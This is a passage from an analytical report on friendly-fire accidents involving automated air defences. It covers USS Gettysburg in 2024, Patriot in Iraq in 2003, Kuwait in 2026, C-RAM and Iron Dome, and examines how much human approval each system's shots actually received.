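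His restraint also shows that his approval was more than nominal, because he could refuse and did so for a minute or more. But he lacked accurate information, and he could not give enough attention to testing it while directing a gun battle. Identifying an unknown aircraft can take longer than deciding what to do about it. Seven minutes is long enough for 28 decisions of 15 seconds each, but the 15-second figure comes from shooting at incoming missiles, where nobody has to check whether the target is carrying passengers.

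Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all considered Rogers's decision reasonable given what he had heard and how little time he had. Crowe wrote that there was "no other prudent or responsible course".

### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they had tried to strike American naval forces more than 200 times by December 2024, when the carrier USS Harry S. Truman arrived. Navy officials later said that more than 30 of their surface warships took part in the campaign. For the first time in decades, Aegis crews repeatedly had to distinguish hostile missiles and drones from their own aircraft.

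Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of Truman's strike group. The Navy's investigators, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that she had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. She rejoined it about three days beforehand. Her officers took no part in planning the strikes that Truman's aircraft flew against the Houthis on 21 December.

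The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he had called his superiors to object. Around that time, the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

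Several systems meant to show the crew where friendly aircraft were had been failing. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00 and had been unreliable for weeks. The IFF equipment failed intermittently, sometimes showing old returns and sometimes omitting the coded military replies, and the sailors on watch did not know it was faulty. Gettysburg was also recovering a helicopter, which required reducing the main radar's coverage until shortly before the ship fired, and the radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar.

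The crew believed all the friendly jets had landed, but two were still approaching the carrier. One of them, a two-seat F/A-18F, had been refuelling other aircraft. Someone on the cruiser had labelled both "unknown", and the crew came to treat the F/A-18F as an anti-ship cruise missile. At about 23:25 Greenwich time, already 22 December in the Red Sea, Gettysburg launched an SM-2 at it. The two airmen watched the missile climb and at first assumed it was chasing a drone. When it turned towards them they ejected, and both survived. Within about a minute the ship fired at the second jet, whose pilot lit his afterburners. The missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind him. The crew targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

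### Who could have stopped it

An operator on Gettysburg may have known that the jet was friendly, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay on the naval blog Station HYPO. Its author, Kevin Eyer, is a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. He drew on conversations with unnamed people and wrote before the Navy released its findings, so his account deserves less weight than the investigation. Eyer writes that one operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet, but the ship then cut back its radar for the helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking up, and the message got stuck in the computer.

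Eyer also described an automatic safeguard against mistaken launches by the crew. Before any missile launch, Aegis sends a coded IFF query, and it blocks the launch if the target gives the correct answer. According to Eyer, software faults were delaying some of the messages the safeguard needed, and nobody had told the crew about the faults. The Navy has confirmed part of this account. An officer told TWZ that the problems between Aegis and the IFF equipment were "across the board" and were not limited to cruisers.

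People outside the ship also had a chance to intervene. Eyer explains that the admiral in charge of a strike group normally practises "command by negation", in which the officers below him act on their own authority and he or his watch officer steps in only to overrule them. This is like having a human on the loop, except that the admiral is supervising people rather than a machine.

This supervision was far too slow to stop either of the cruiser's missiles. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed that the display marked the supposed missile as friendly, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The missiles fly for only seconds, so both flights had ended by then. Eyer adds that someone on the carrier had said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly,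 but not loudly or often enough. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

### Which mode was Gettysburg in?

American Homefront Project (2025) reports that Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis, so the ship presumably had an automatic firing option. Neither the summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) nor the press accounts of the full report name the mode the ship was using. The Navy censored many of the conclusions before publishing them.

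The wording of the findings suggests that a person ordered the shots. The investigators criticised the captain's "decision to shoot" and "decision to engage", and they attributed the error to his poor grasp of the situation, which his team had failed to correct. If the computer had fired on preset criteria, they would probably have discussed who had activated Auto-Special and why the parameters covered a friendly jet. According to Eyer, individual sailors also mislabelled the jet and failed to speak up.

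This is not conclusive, because a captain is responsible for what his ship fires in any mode, and investigators might also describe a badly timed switch to Auto-Special as his decision. Most likely, people approved both launches, either with manual targeting or with the computer proposing targets under Auto SM, but the public evidence does not establish which.

The small size of the attack is another reason to doubt that the crew needed Auto-Special. Four incoming weapons, at 15 seconds each, would take an officer one minute. If the Houthis sent them over an hour, as Eyer's account implies, the strike group was far from the saturation that would have made human approval impossible.

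### Speed, and what the Navy repaired

Speed pressure was only part of what went wrong on Gettysburg, and perhaps the smaller part. The investigators called the accident entirely avoidable and traced it to the ship's separation from its group, poor teamwork, equipment known to be unreliable and sailors who did not follow procedures. These problems all began before the last minute, but they left the crew with no quick way to identify a jet that reappeared on radar close to the carrier during an attack. With 10 more minutes, the crew could have called the carrier and asked how many jets were still in the air.

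Hodges received much harsher treatment than Rogers. The investigators found his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, whereas Crist had asked whether Rogers decided correctly on the facts that had reached him. Rogers's decision might have failed the later test, because consoles aboard Vincennes showed the aircraft climbing. Under the stricter test, a captain has to worry about what his crew knows and has not told him, which gives him a reason to slow down when he can.

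Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Eyer maintained that this was a scheduled change of command, not a dismissal for cause. But Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved Hodges of his post and would not say what other action it had taken. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk in the strike group.

The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including those affecting IFF, and has started 15 training initiatives. In 1988 Crowe similarly recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that a captain would not have to look for this on a smaller display. Both sets of repairs would give the crew better information without changing who fires. There are good reasons not to hand such cases to Auto-Special. The computer would have relied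 on the same faulty IFF messages as Gettysburg's crew, and in the Strait of Hormuz it could have used a label that presumed every aircraft from Iran to be an enemy.

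## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: three airmen killed by their own side

The US Army faced much the same choice as the Navy when it decided how to use Patriot, its main air-defence missile system, but relied far more on the computer. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. Between those dates, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted him. Investigators blamed broken equipment, missing communications and the Army's practice of teaching crews to trust the machine and fire early.

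### How Patriot classifies and engages targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. The radar tracks an object, and a computer classifies it by signs such as its flight path and whether it answers IFF. The object may be an aircraft, a cruise missile, a tactical ballistic missile (a short-range rocket that climbs and then falls on its target) or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and so threatens the battery itself. The crew should then consider other information, such as the routes of friendly aircraft, and apply the rules of engagement.

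Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, which puts the operator on the loop. The operator can abort the interceptor in flight in both modes.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at the main contractor telling him that they had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against long-range nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, the computer fought most of the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space. But Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where a computer is more likely to mislabel what it tracks. He also complains that operators who switch on the automatic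 mode have few ways to influence what it does next.

Some in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal mode from the start. Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the opposite view, at least for attacks by aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

The need to stop ballistic missiles led the Army to accept automatic engagement. From 1988 it upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ones, and even Hawley agrees that such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to approve directly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Outside scientists disputed how well Patriot had worked, and Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that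 by 2003 crews were running the system largely automatically.

During the invasion, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but if the computer labelled an aircraft as a missile, the rules allowed them to fire at it.

### The Tornado, 22 March

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which shared evidence with the US Army's investigators. At 23:48 Greenwich time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for ballistic missiles aimed at ground troops. When the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile coming straight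 at the battery. The Tornado did not answer an IFF query, and the battery's crew launched a missile. It hit the aircraft at about 17,900 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the accident, describes the Tornado's approach as a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the runway and then dives. A landing aircraft could therefore meet the computer's loose criteria for a missile.

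IFF should have corrected the mistake. Coalition aircraft could answer IFF queries with an encrypted reply, Mode 4, or a simpler one, Mode 1. The Tornado's ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that would not have shown in the cockpit. The battery could not use Mode 1 either, because nobody had loaded the codes into its equipment.

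The crew also could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a view of the wider air traffic would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. McCarthy argues that the radio relay was too slow for checking a single track during an attack, but that the battalion could have used it beforehand to pass on narrower missile criteria for the crew to type in.

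Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds, but in a passage about ballistic missiles, which leave less time than most threats. The board's figure is probably the better guide, because the board was examining this event and had statements from American witnesses. Both figures could be right if most of the minute had passed before the crew began to consider the track, but neither source suggests this.

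A minute might not be enough to identify an unknown aircraft, especially over a radio relay, as the Vincennes case showed, but this crew may not have needed to. The board concluded that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was risky, since a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had done little to teach them to identify false alarms.

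The published findings do not specify which mode the battery was using. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile and criticises the training that led them to fire early, which suggests that a person authorised the shot. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on the automatic mode for both shootdowns but does not describe this battery's settings. Whichever mode was in use, US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the US military report *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

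### The F-16, 25 March

Three days later an F-16 pilot learned from his instruments that a radar had targeted him. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on automated systems that went wrong. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, and FlightGlobal (2004) identifies it as an MPQ-53, Patriot's main radar. Neither account gives the battery's mode or the number of seconds the pilot had.

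Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the battery, saw a flash of white light and thought it was an Iraqi mortar attack. He also described operators looking at false tracks that the computer had labelled as incoming ballistic missiles and wondering whether they were real.

In this case a pilot chose the target, but having a human approve the shot did not protect the battery, because he made the same kind of mistake as the Tornado's attackers. His automatic warning that a radar had targeted him was accurate, but he wrongly assumed the radar belonged to the enemy.

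### The F/A-18, 2 April

Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that one of his main worries was avoiding American Patriots, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April he and another F/A-18 pilot were returning to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot missile killed him near Karbala.

There are two accounts of how that happened. According to Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre above it. The command centre also marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary does not explain why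 a jet looked like a much faster missile.

According to Hawley, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before a battery fired, so they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer handling engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know how the batteries were set or forgot. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet.

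Standby had been a makeshift way of restoring human consent to an automatic system. If Hawley is right, the tactical director gave that consent without realising it. The commanders' order required a person to take a second look, but the system could fire without one once a launcher was ready.

Hawley and Central Command agree that everyone involved believed they were facing a missile and that the order leading to the launch came from battalion level. They disagree about whether the officer meant to fire and whether the original track was White's jet. Hawley studied the board's papers and interviewed people who knew the system, which makes his technical detail credible, but he published nearly 14 years after the event. Central Command's summary was written sooner but is less specific. An official who knew that readying the launchers had caused the launch might have shortened this to an order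 to launch, but that is a guess.

The operators also gave too much weight to the agreement between the batteries. Both batteries were using the same kind of radar and the same software in the same area, so they could easily have shared a fault, and one was not an independent check on the other. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, asked publicly whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system had contributed to White's death, while the Army's investigation was still secret.

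The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crew, unlike the board, did not know at the time that the target was an American jet. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the reprimand was apparently never issued.

After White's death, the Air Force, which already had operational control of Patriot, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. This restored human approval for every shot, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask first. In effect, the order took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, so the restriction did no harm.

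### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The two aircraft are the 18% of engagements that the Army laboratory reported. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the Iraqi missiles hurt anyone, and the board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

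Patriot engaged nine of the missiles Iraq launched. According to the Arms Control Association, it left another 14 alone. Four of the 14 were reportedly out of range and one exploded soon after launch. Officials gave no reason for ignoring the other nine, though they implied that at least three had seemed harmless.

During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over an area with some 60 Patriot units, so Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile can still be wrong about a large share of the objects it classifies as missiles.

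Suppose that a crew fires on every track the computer labels as a missile, and that nine of those tracks really are missiles. The share of shots aimed at friendly aircraft then depends on how often the computer mislabels a flight:

| Flights mislabelled as missiles | Expected number in 41,000 | Share of shots aimed at friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8 | 48% |
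| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The third row shows the actual result. In the second row, the computer is right about 99.98% of friendly flights, yet almost half the shots would be at the operator's own side. An operator who learned that accuracy figure might reasonably trust the computer. To know which shots to refuse, he would have to remember how rare real missiles were, and his training had concentrated on what to do when one appeared.

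The 18% counts only tracks that led to a shot, so it does not measure how often Patriot mislabelled tracks overall. Riggs described operators facing several false missile tracks, and with only 11 engagements in the war, most of those tracks must have passed without a launch. It is not clear whether operators held their fire or the tracks vanished before anyone could shoot.

Nine missiles in 30 days is far from a saturation attack. The Defense Science Board thought largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. Crews in 2003 were under pressure to act fast because they had only a few seconds to engage each ballistic missile. A commander could have allowed for that without letting crews accept every label the computer produced.

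### Boredom, drills and a warm body at the console

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's senior air-defence officer, asked how crews could become vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." His question reached Hawley, whose laboratory spent months reading the boards' documents, interviewing experts and watching crews train.

Hawley concluded that the operators' job had changed without the Army noticing. Patriot began as a slightly more automatic version of Hawk, an earlier missile system that people controlled mostly by hand. Over 25 years the Army automated more of the system until the operators mainly monitored it. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. They also get out of practice, so when the machine fails they are slow to notice and to work out what is happening. Hawley found that the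 designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, with little study of what those tasks were or whether a person could do them.

Operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this knowledge did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Instead, the Army encouraged them to trust the system without question. After 1991 it also reduced training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

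The Army trained Patriot crews for air battles the same way it trained them to set up the equipment. Crews practised the steps until they could do them without error, and the Army then certified them as ready. A crew could do well on the drills without ever facing a case where it should disbelieve the screen. The Army's own board criticised these "rote drills" for displacing judgment, and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

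Hawley called the result automation bias. He mainly blamed the institution, since the operators who trusted the computer were doing what their instructors and commanders had taught them. This is also why the decision of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado looks like nominal approval, even if one of them authorised the launch. They probably had time to refuse, but they lacked the information they needed, and their training discouraged refusal.

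Hawley writes that Patriot operated under a formal requirement for "positive human control", but that no one clearly defined it and, in his experience, it had little effect. He says officials considered it met as long as a "warm body" was at the controls. The statute he cites concerns defences that strike strategic missiles early in their flight, so its wording does not obviously cover Patriot. He concludes that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

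Hawley is both a witness and an interested party. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the air-defence community about automation, and he reports that an Army investigator later told him it had predicted everything that happened. His laboratory published it only in 2005, and he concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error people will make but not when or how often. But Vane had already suspected unwarranted trust, and the RAF board and the Defense Science Board both criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. Hawley thinks automatic fire is necessary against many ballistic missiles at once, and he warns that operators who interfere too much could lose such a battle.

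### The Army and the Navy compared

Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot with Aegis and attribute much of the difference in how the two systems were used to the services. The Army organized its crews and written guidance around the computer's reliability rather than human decisions.

Aegis crews can automate one step at a time, whereas Patriot's automatic mode is close to a single switch. The Patriot crew in Kuwait also had fewer people to check a track than an Aegis ship does. The Defense Science Board remarked that a battery on the battlefield can be "very much alone," and this crew was two people in a van whose nearest second opinion had to come through a radio relay.

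Army planners had come to accept that two people in a van were no longer enough. In 2006 they tested a new battalion command post, the Fire Coordination Center, modelled in part on the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser. Yet Hawley found that two decades of official assessments of Patriot's human side had never mentioned the Vincennes accident, although specialists had discussed it widely.

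The comparison does not show that the Navy's way is safer overall. Vincennes killed far more people than Patriot did in 2003, even though its captain personally decided to fire. Gettysburg fired at friendly jets even though its control room was well staffed and a person most likely approved each launch. No one has published how many friendly aircraft each service's crews tracked, so their friendly-fire rates cannot be compared. The Aegis crews in those accidents also faced aircraft and cruise missiles, which usually leave crews more time to decide than ballistic missiles do.

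The accidents suggest that ships have a more limited advantage. More people on a ship have a chance to question a machine's mistake, but this does not help when the people make the mistake themselves, as they did on Vincennes.

### What the Army fixed and what it left

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot, better identification friend or foe (IFF) and a better shared picture of the airspace. Hawley's laboratory called for a redesign of the operators' role and for crews with much more expertise. The Army did best on the equipment recommendations.

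According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the Army replaced the standby workaround with a new setting, Weapon Safe, which required operators to consent explicitly before the system engaged a track. It had the same effect as standby without the drawbacks, and it moved Patriot back towards having a human in the loop. The Army also added oversight to the chain of people who approve an engagement, put cases like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews how to query the computer's labels. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong.

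The Army did not build up the expertise of its Patriot crews. Hawley's team showed it a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases, and the course went well. Units got the extra training equipment, but hardly anyone adopted the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. By 2011 the Pentagon's head of operational testing had said that Patriot now demanded more skill than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that courses were still not much longer and that the Army still moved people out of the job before they became good at it.

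In tests of the new software in 2006, simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, who took part as an evaluator. The request to release the software to the Army mostly left out the human problems. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred whenever a test departed from its script.

The strictest change lasted longest, and in 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve any Patriot shot. A human made the decision, but from outside the van, so Hawley's doubts about the crew inside would matter again whenever a commander gave them back that authority to save time.

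After the accident, the head of the RAF's Strike Command asked for every aircraft's IFF to be checked after take-off and for a cockpit warning of any kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The US Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and that the board could not understand why nobody had fixed the problem. IFF faults were still misleading the crew of USS Gettysburg in 2024.

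### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026 three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, quotes Central Command's statement that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking. The command did not name the weapon, so its statement does not show whether Patriot, the system involved in 2003, was responsible.

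A later report gives a different explanation. According to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian account of a Wall Street Journal story, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot mistook the jets for enemies and fired three missiles, all of which hit. Central Command declined to comment. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that data from the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, list all three losses as friendly fire. Central Command does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

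The evidence so far gives no reason to blame Patriot or any automatic mode. If the Journal's sources are right, a person fired at each jet. The sources also said that Kuwaiti forces were on the highest alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when the jets appeared on radar. That resembles the 1988 guidance to American ships in the Gulf on how to treat tracks from Iran.

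## Defences against rockets, mortars and anti-tank missiles

Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado as a missile because a jet coming in to land can fly much like one. Few harmless things fly like a mortar shell, so defences against shells and rockets can identify targets more easily, though they often have less time to do it. Some, including Israel's Iron Dome and the land-based version of Phalanx that the US military sent to Iraq, protect a place such as a base or a town. Others, known as active protection systems, protect a single vehicle against anti-tank weapons and have too little time for anyone to approve a shot.

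### How long a shell stays in the air

A mortar throws its shell high so that it drops steeply onto the target. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at an angle θ towards a point R metres away on level ground flies for

T = √(2R × tan θ / g) seconds,

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 45 degrees tan θ is 1. Mortar crews fire at 45 degrees or steeper, and steeper angles and air resistance both lengthen the flight, so the 45-degree figure is a minimum. An American 60 mm mortar reaches about 3.5 km and a 120 mm one about 7.2 km.

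The defender cannot spend all of that time deciding. According to Army Recognition's *C-RAM Centurion Phalanx*, the land-based gun typically fires about 300 rounds at a target, which takes four to six seconds depending on its rate of fire. The table includes six seconds for firing and an assumed five seconds for the radar to find the shell and plot its path.

| Distance to the mortar | Shortest flight time | Time left for a person |
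|---|---|---|
| 1.5 km | 17 s | 6 s |
| 3.5 km | 27 s | 16 s |
| 7.2 km | 38 s | 27 s |

An officer who needs 15 seconds, the figure from the ship studies, could approve one engagement at the two longer distances and none at the shortest. Steep mortar fire gives the defender more time, and a shell fired at 70 degrees from 1.5 km stays in the air for 29 seconds. Rockets usually fly on flatter paths and leave less time.

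### Land-based Phalanx

In June 2004 American commanders in Iraq urgently requested protection against rockets and mortars. The military set up a network of sensors and alarms there in February 2005 and added Phalanx guns at one base that May. It called the whole system C-RAM, for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. The Pentagon's testing office, in its 2006 report *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, found it very effective at reducing casualties, but noted that crews were using procedures improvised during demonstrations and in Iraq.

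The gun also needed different ammunition on land. Murdoc (2005), in *R2-D2 vs. Mortar Rounds*, explained that heavy armour-piercing rounds fall harmlessly into the sea but would endanger people in a city. The land version therefore fires shells that explode in the air.

Once the radars detect a shell, a computer predicts its path and landing point. A human operator then certifies the target, an alarm tells everyone on the base to take cover, and the gun fires, according to Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*. The people who decide sit in an engagement centre away from the guns. Under the rule at a large base in Baghdad, the battle captain (the officer in charge) orders the gun to fire if the airspace is clear and the track meets the criteria for a rocket or mortar shell, according to *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex*, from DVIDS, the US military's media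 service.

The captain's approval is a better check for friendly aircraft than for whether the object is a shell. The computer has already plotted the object's path, and an officer with a few seconds can hardly redo the calculation, so his agreement that it is a shell is close to a formality. He may have better information about friendly aircraft than the gun has. The naval Phalanx did not use IFF, and helicopters often fly over a base. An officer with a good picture of the air traffic can see a helicopter in the line of fire, and may know about it before the alarm sounds. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, makes a similar point about Patriot and Aegis in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), where he writes that the ability to return quickly to human control matters especially when friendly aircraft are in the defended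 airspace.

Refusing to fire is also less dangerous here than at sea. The alarm gives people on the base a few seconds to take cover whether or not the gun fires, while a frigate's crew cannot get out of the way of an Exocet.

The military's published accounts do not say how often battle captains refused to fire. Military writers produced most of them and had reason to present the system well, but the accounts still describe conditions that encourage automation bias. *C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets* (Lawrence, 2009) describes an operator who sat through six months of silent shifts before his first rocket alert. The National Guard soldiers who ran the guns at Al Asad air base in 2021 were mostly artillerymen and maintainers by training. *Iowa Soldiers make history in U.S. Army air defense mission* (Smith, 2022) calls air defence "a completely foreign mission" for them.

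Phalanx can fire by itself, but the Army chose to require human approval before it fired on land, where friendly aircraft were close by and shells often took 20 seconds or more to arrive. C-RAM did not take a decision away from anyone, because soldiers had never shot down mortar shells by hand.

Estimates of C-RAM's success rate are high but come without test data. Army Recognition says it could stop 70–80% of the rockets and shells within its gun's range, and a trainer quoted in Army Technology's *C-RAM system* claimed more than 80% against mortar rounds. The War Zone's *Centurion’s Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets* gives the range as under a mile. In January 2021 crews also used the guns against drones at Baghdad airport.

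### Who fires Iron Dome?

Iron Dome, which Israel has used since 2011, launches guided missiles at short-range rockets and shells. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the system normally does not fire at those heading for open ground. In Moment's *Inside the Iron Dome* (2018), Chanoch Levin, who ran the project at the state-owned manufacturer Rafael, said his team chose this approach to save money, because only about a quarter of the rockets landed where they could hurt people.

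Most of the selection therefore happens before anyone has to consider firing. During the 2014 Gaza war, militants launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells. Israel treated around 800 as threats to populated areas and shot down 735, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)* by CSIS, an American think tank.

Published accounts contradict each other on who decides about the rest. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes management by consent. The computer compares more than 800 possible interceptions for each target and proposes the best one, but needs the operator's permission to launch. The operator can approve the proposal, choose another interception or override the system. Lapidot (2016), who interviewed Israel's air-defence commanders, also reports that a person has to press the launch button.

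But according to Moment's account of the project, the designers left people out of the decision. With less than 15 seconds available, an automated system would make the whole choice, and the five soldiers monitoring it would have no time to press a "Fire!" button.

In Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers*, Lieutenant Dima Kisilov described how his battery detected four rockets flying from Egypt's Sinai peninsula towards the Israeli city of Eilat in February 2017. He checked that they were not birds, consulted a technician whose screen showed slightly different data, and decided to intercept. It took 14 seconds in all. He said the system had "no such thing as auto-pilot".

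Kisilov is the better source on how a battery works in service because he described something he had done, while Moment described a design choice made before the first battery existed. Both could be right if Iron Dome has an automatic setting for the shortest flights, but neither account mentions one.

Even where operators approve launches, they may not approve each one separately. Kisilov made a single decision about four rockets. In August 2011 Hamas, which ruled Gaza, fired more than 11 rockets at the city of Beersheba at once. At 14 seconds each, 11 separate decisions would have taken over two and a half minutes. An operator facing that attack would have had to approve the barrage as a whole or let some rockets through.

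Operators also seem to have little room to refuse. Iron Dome's battalion commander told Lapidot that the officer in charge had full discretion within policy, but that once a target met the criteria, he intercepted it. Defence officials argued that the 2014 war had vindicated the human role, because they later judged only one of hundreds of interceptions unnecessary. But that figure does not show how many bad proposals, if any, the operators rejected.

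### Gunfire, a fighter jet and friendly drones

On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome fired at machine-gun bullets from a Hamas exercise in Gaza, which it had misidentified as rockets heading towards the Israeli village of Zikim. Gross reported that it launched about 20 interceptors at roughly $50,000 each (*$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*), while Ahronheim (2018) reported 10 (*IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*).

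Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who led Israel's air defences, denied any human or technical error. The military had made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border. The blog post *Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* (2018) quotes him as saying "we had five seconds to decide". Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reported that a false alarm had also caused a battery to fire in November 2015, when an upgrade had raised its sensitivity.

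If Haimovich was right that the gunfire looked like a missile "in every way", an operator with five seconds had no grounds for refusing. The human decision that mattered was the sensitivity setting, which someone had chosen with much more time to think. Haimovich said the air force constantly had to balance sensitivity against false alarms. Afterwards, Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions, and Gross thought they might have done so in the mistaken belief that Hamas had been firing at Israel.

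Operators corrected a more dangerous error in May 2021, during another round of fighting in Gaza. An Iron Dome missile flew at an Israeli F-15, and its operators made it self-destruct seconds before it would have hit. According to Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021), the airmen learned of it only after landing, when they found shrapnel damage. Whatever check the operators had made before launch had failed, but they saved the jet because they could still stop the missile in flight.

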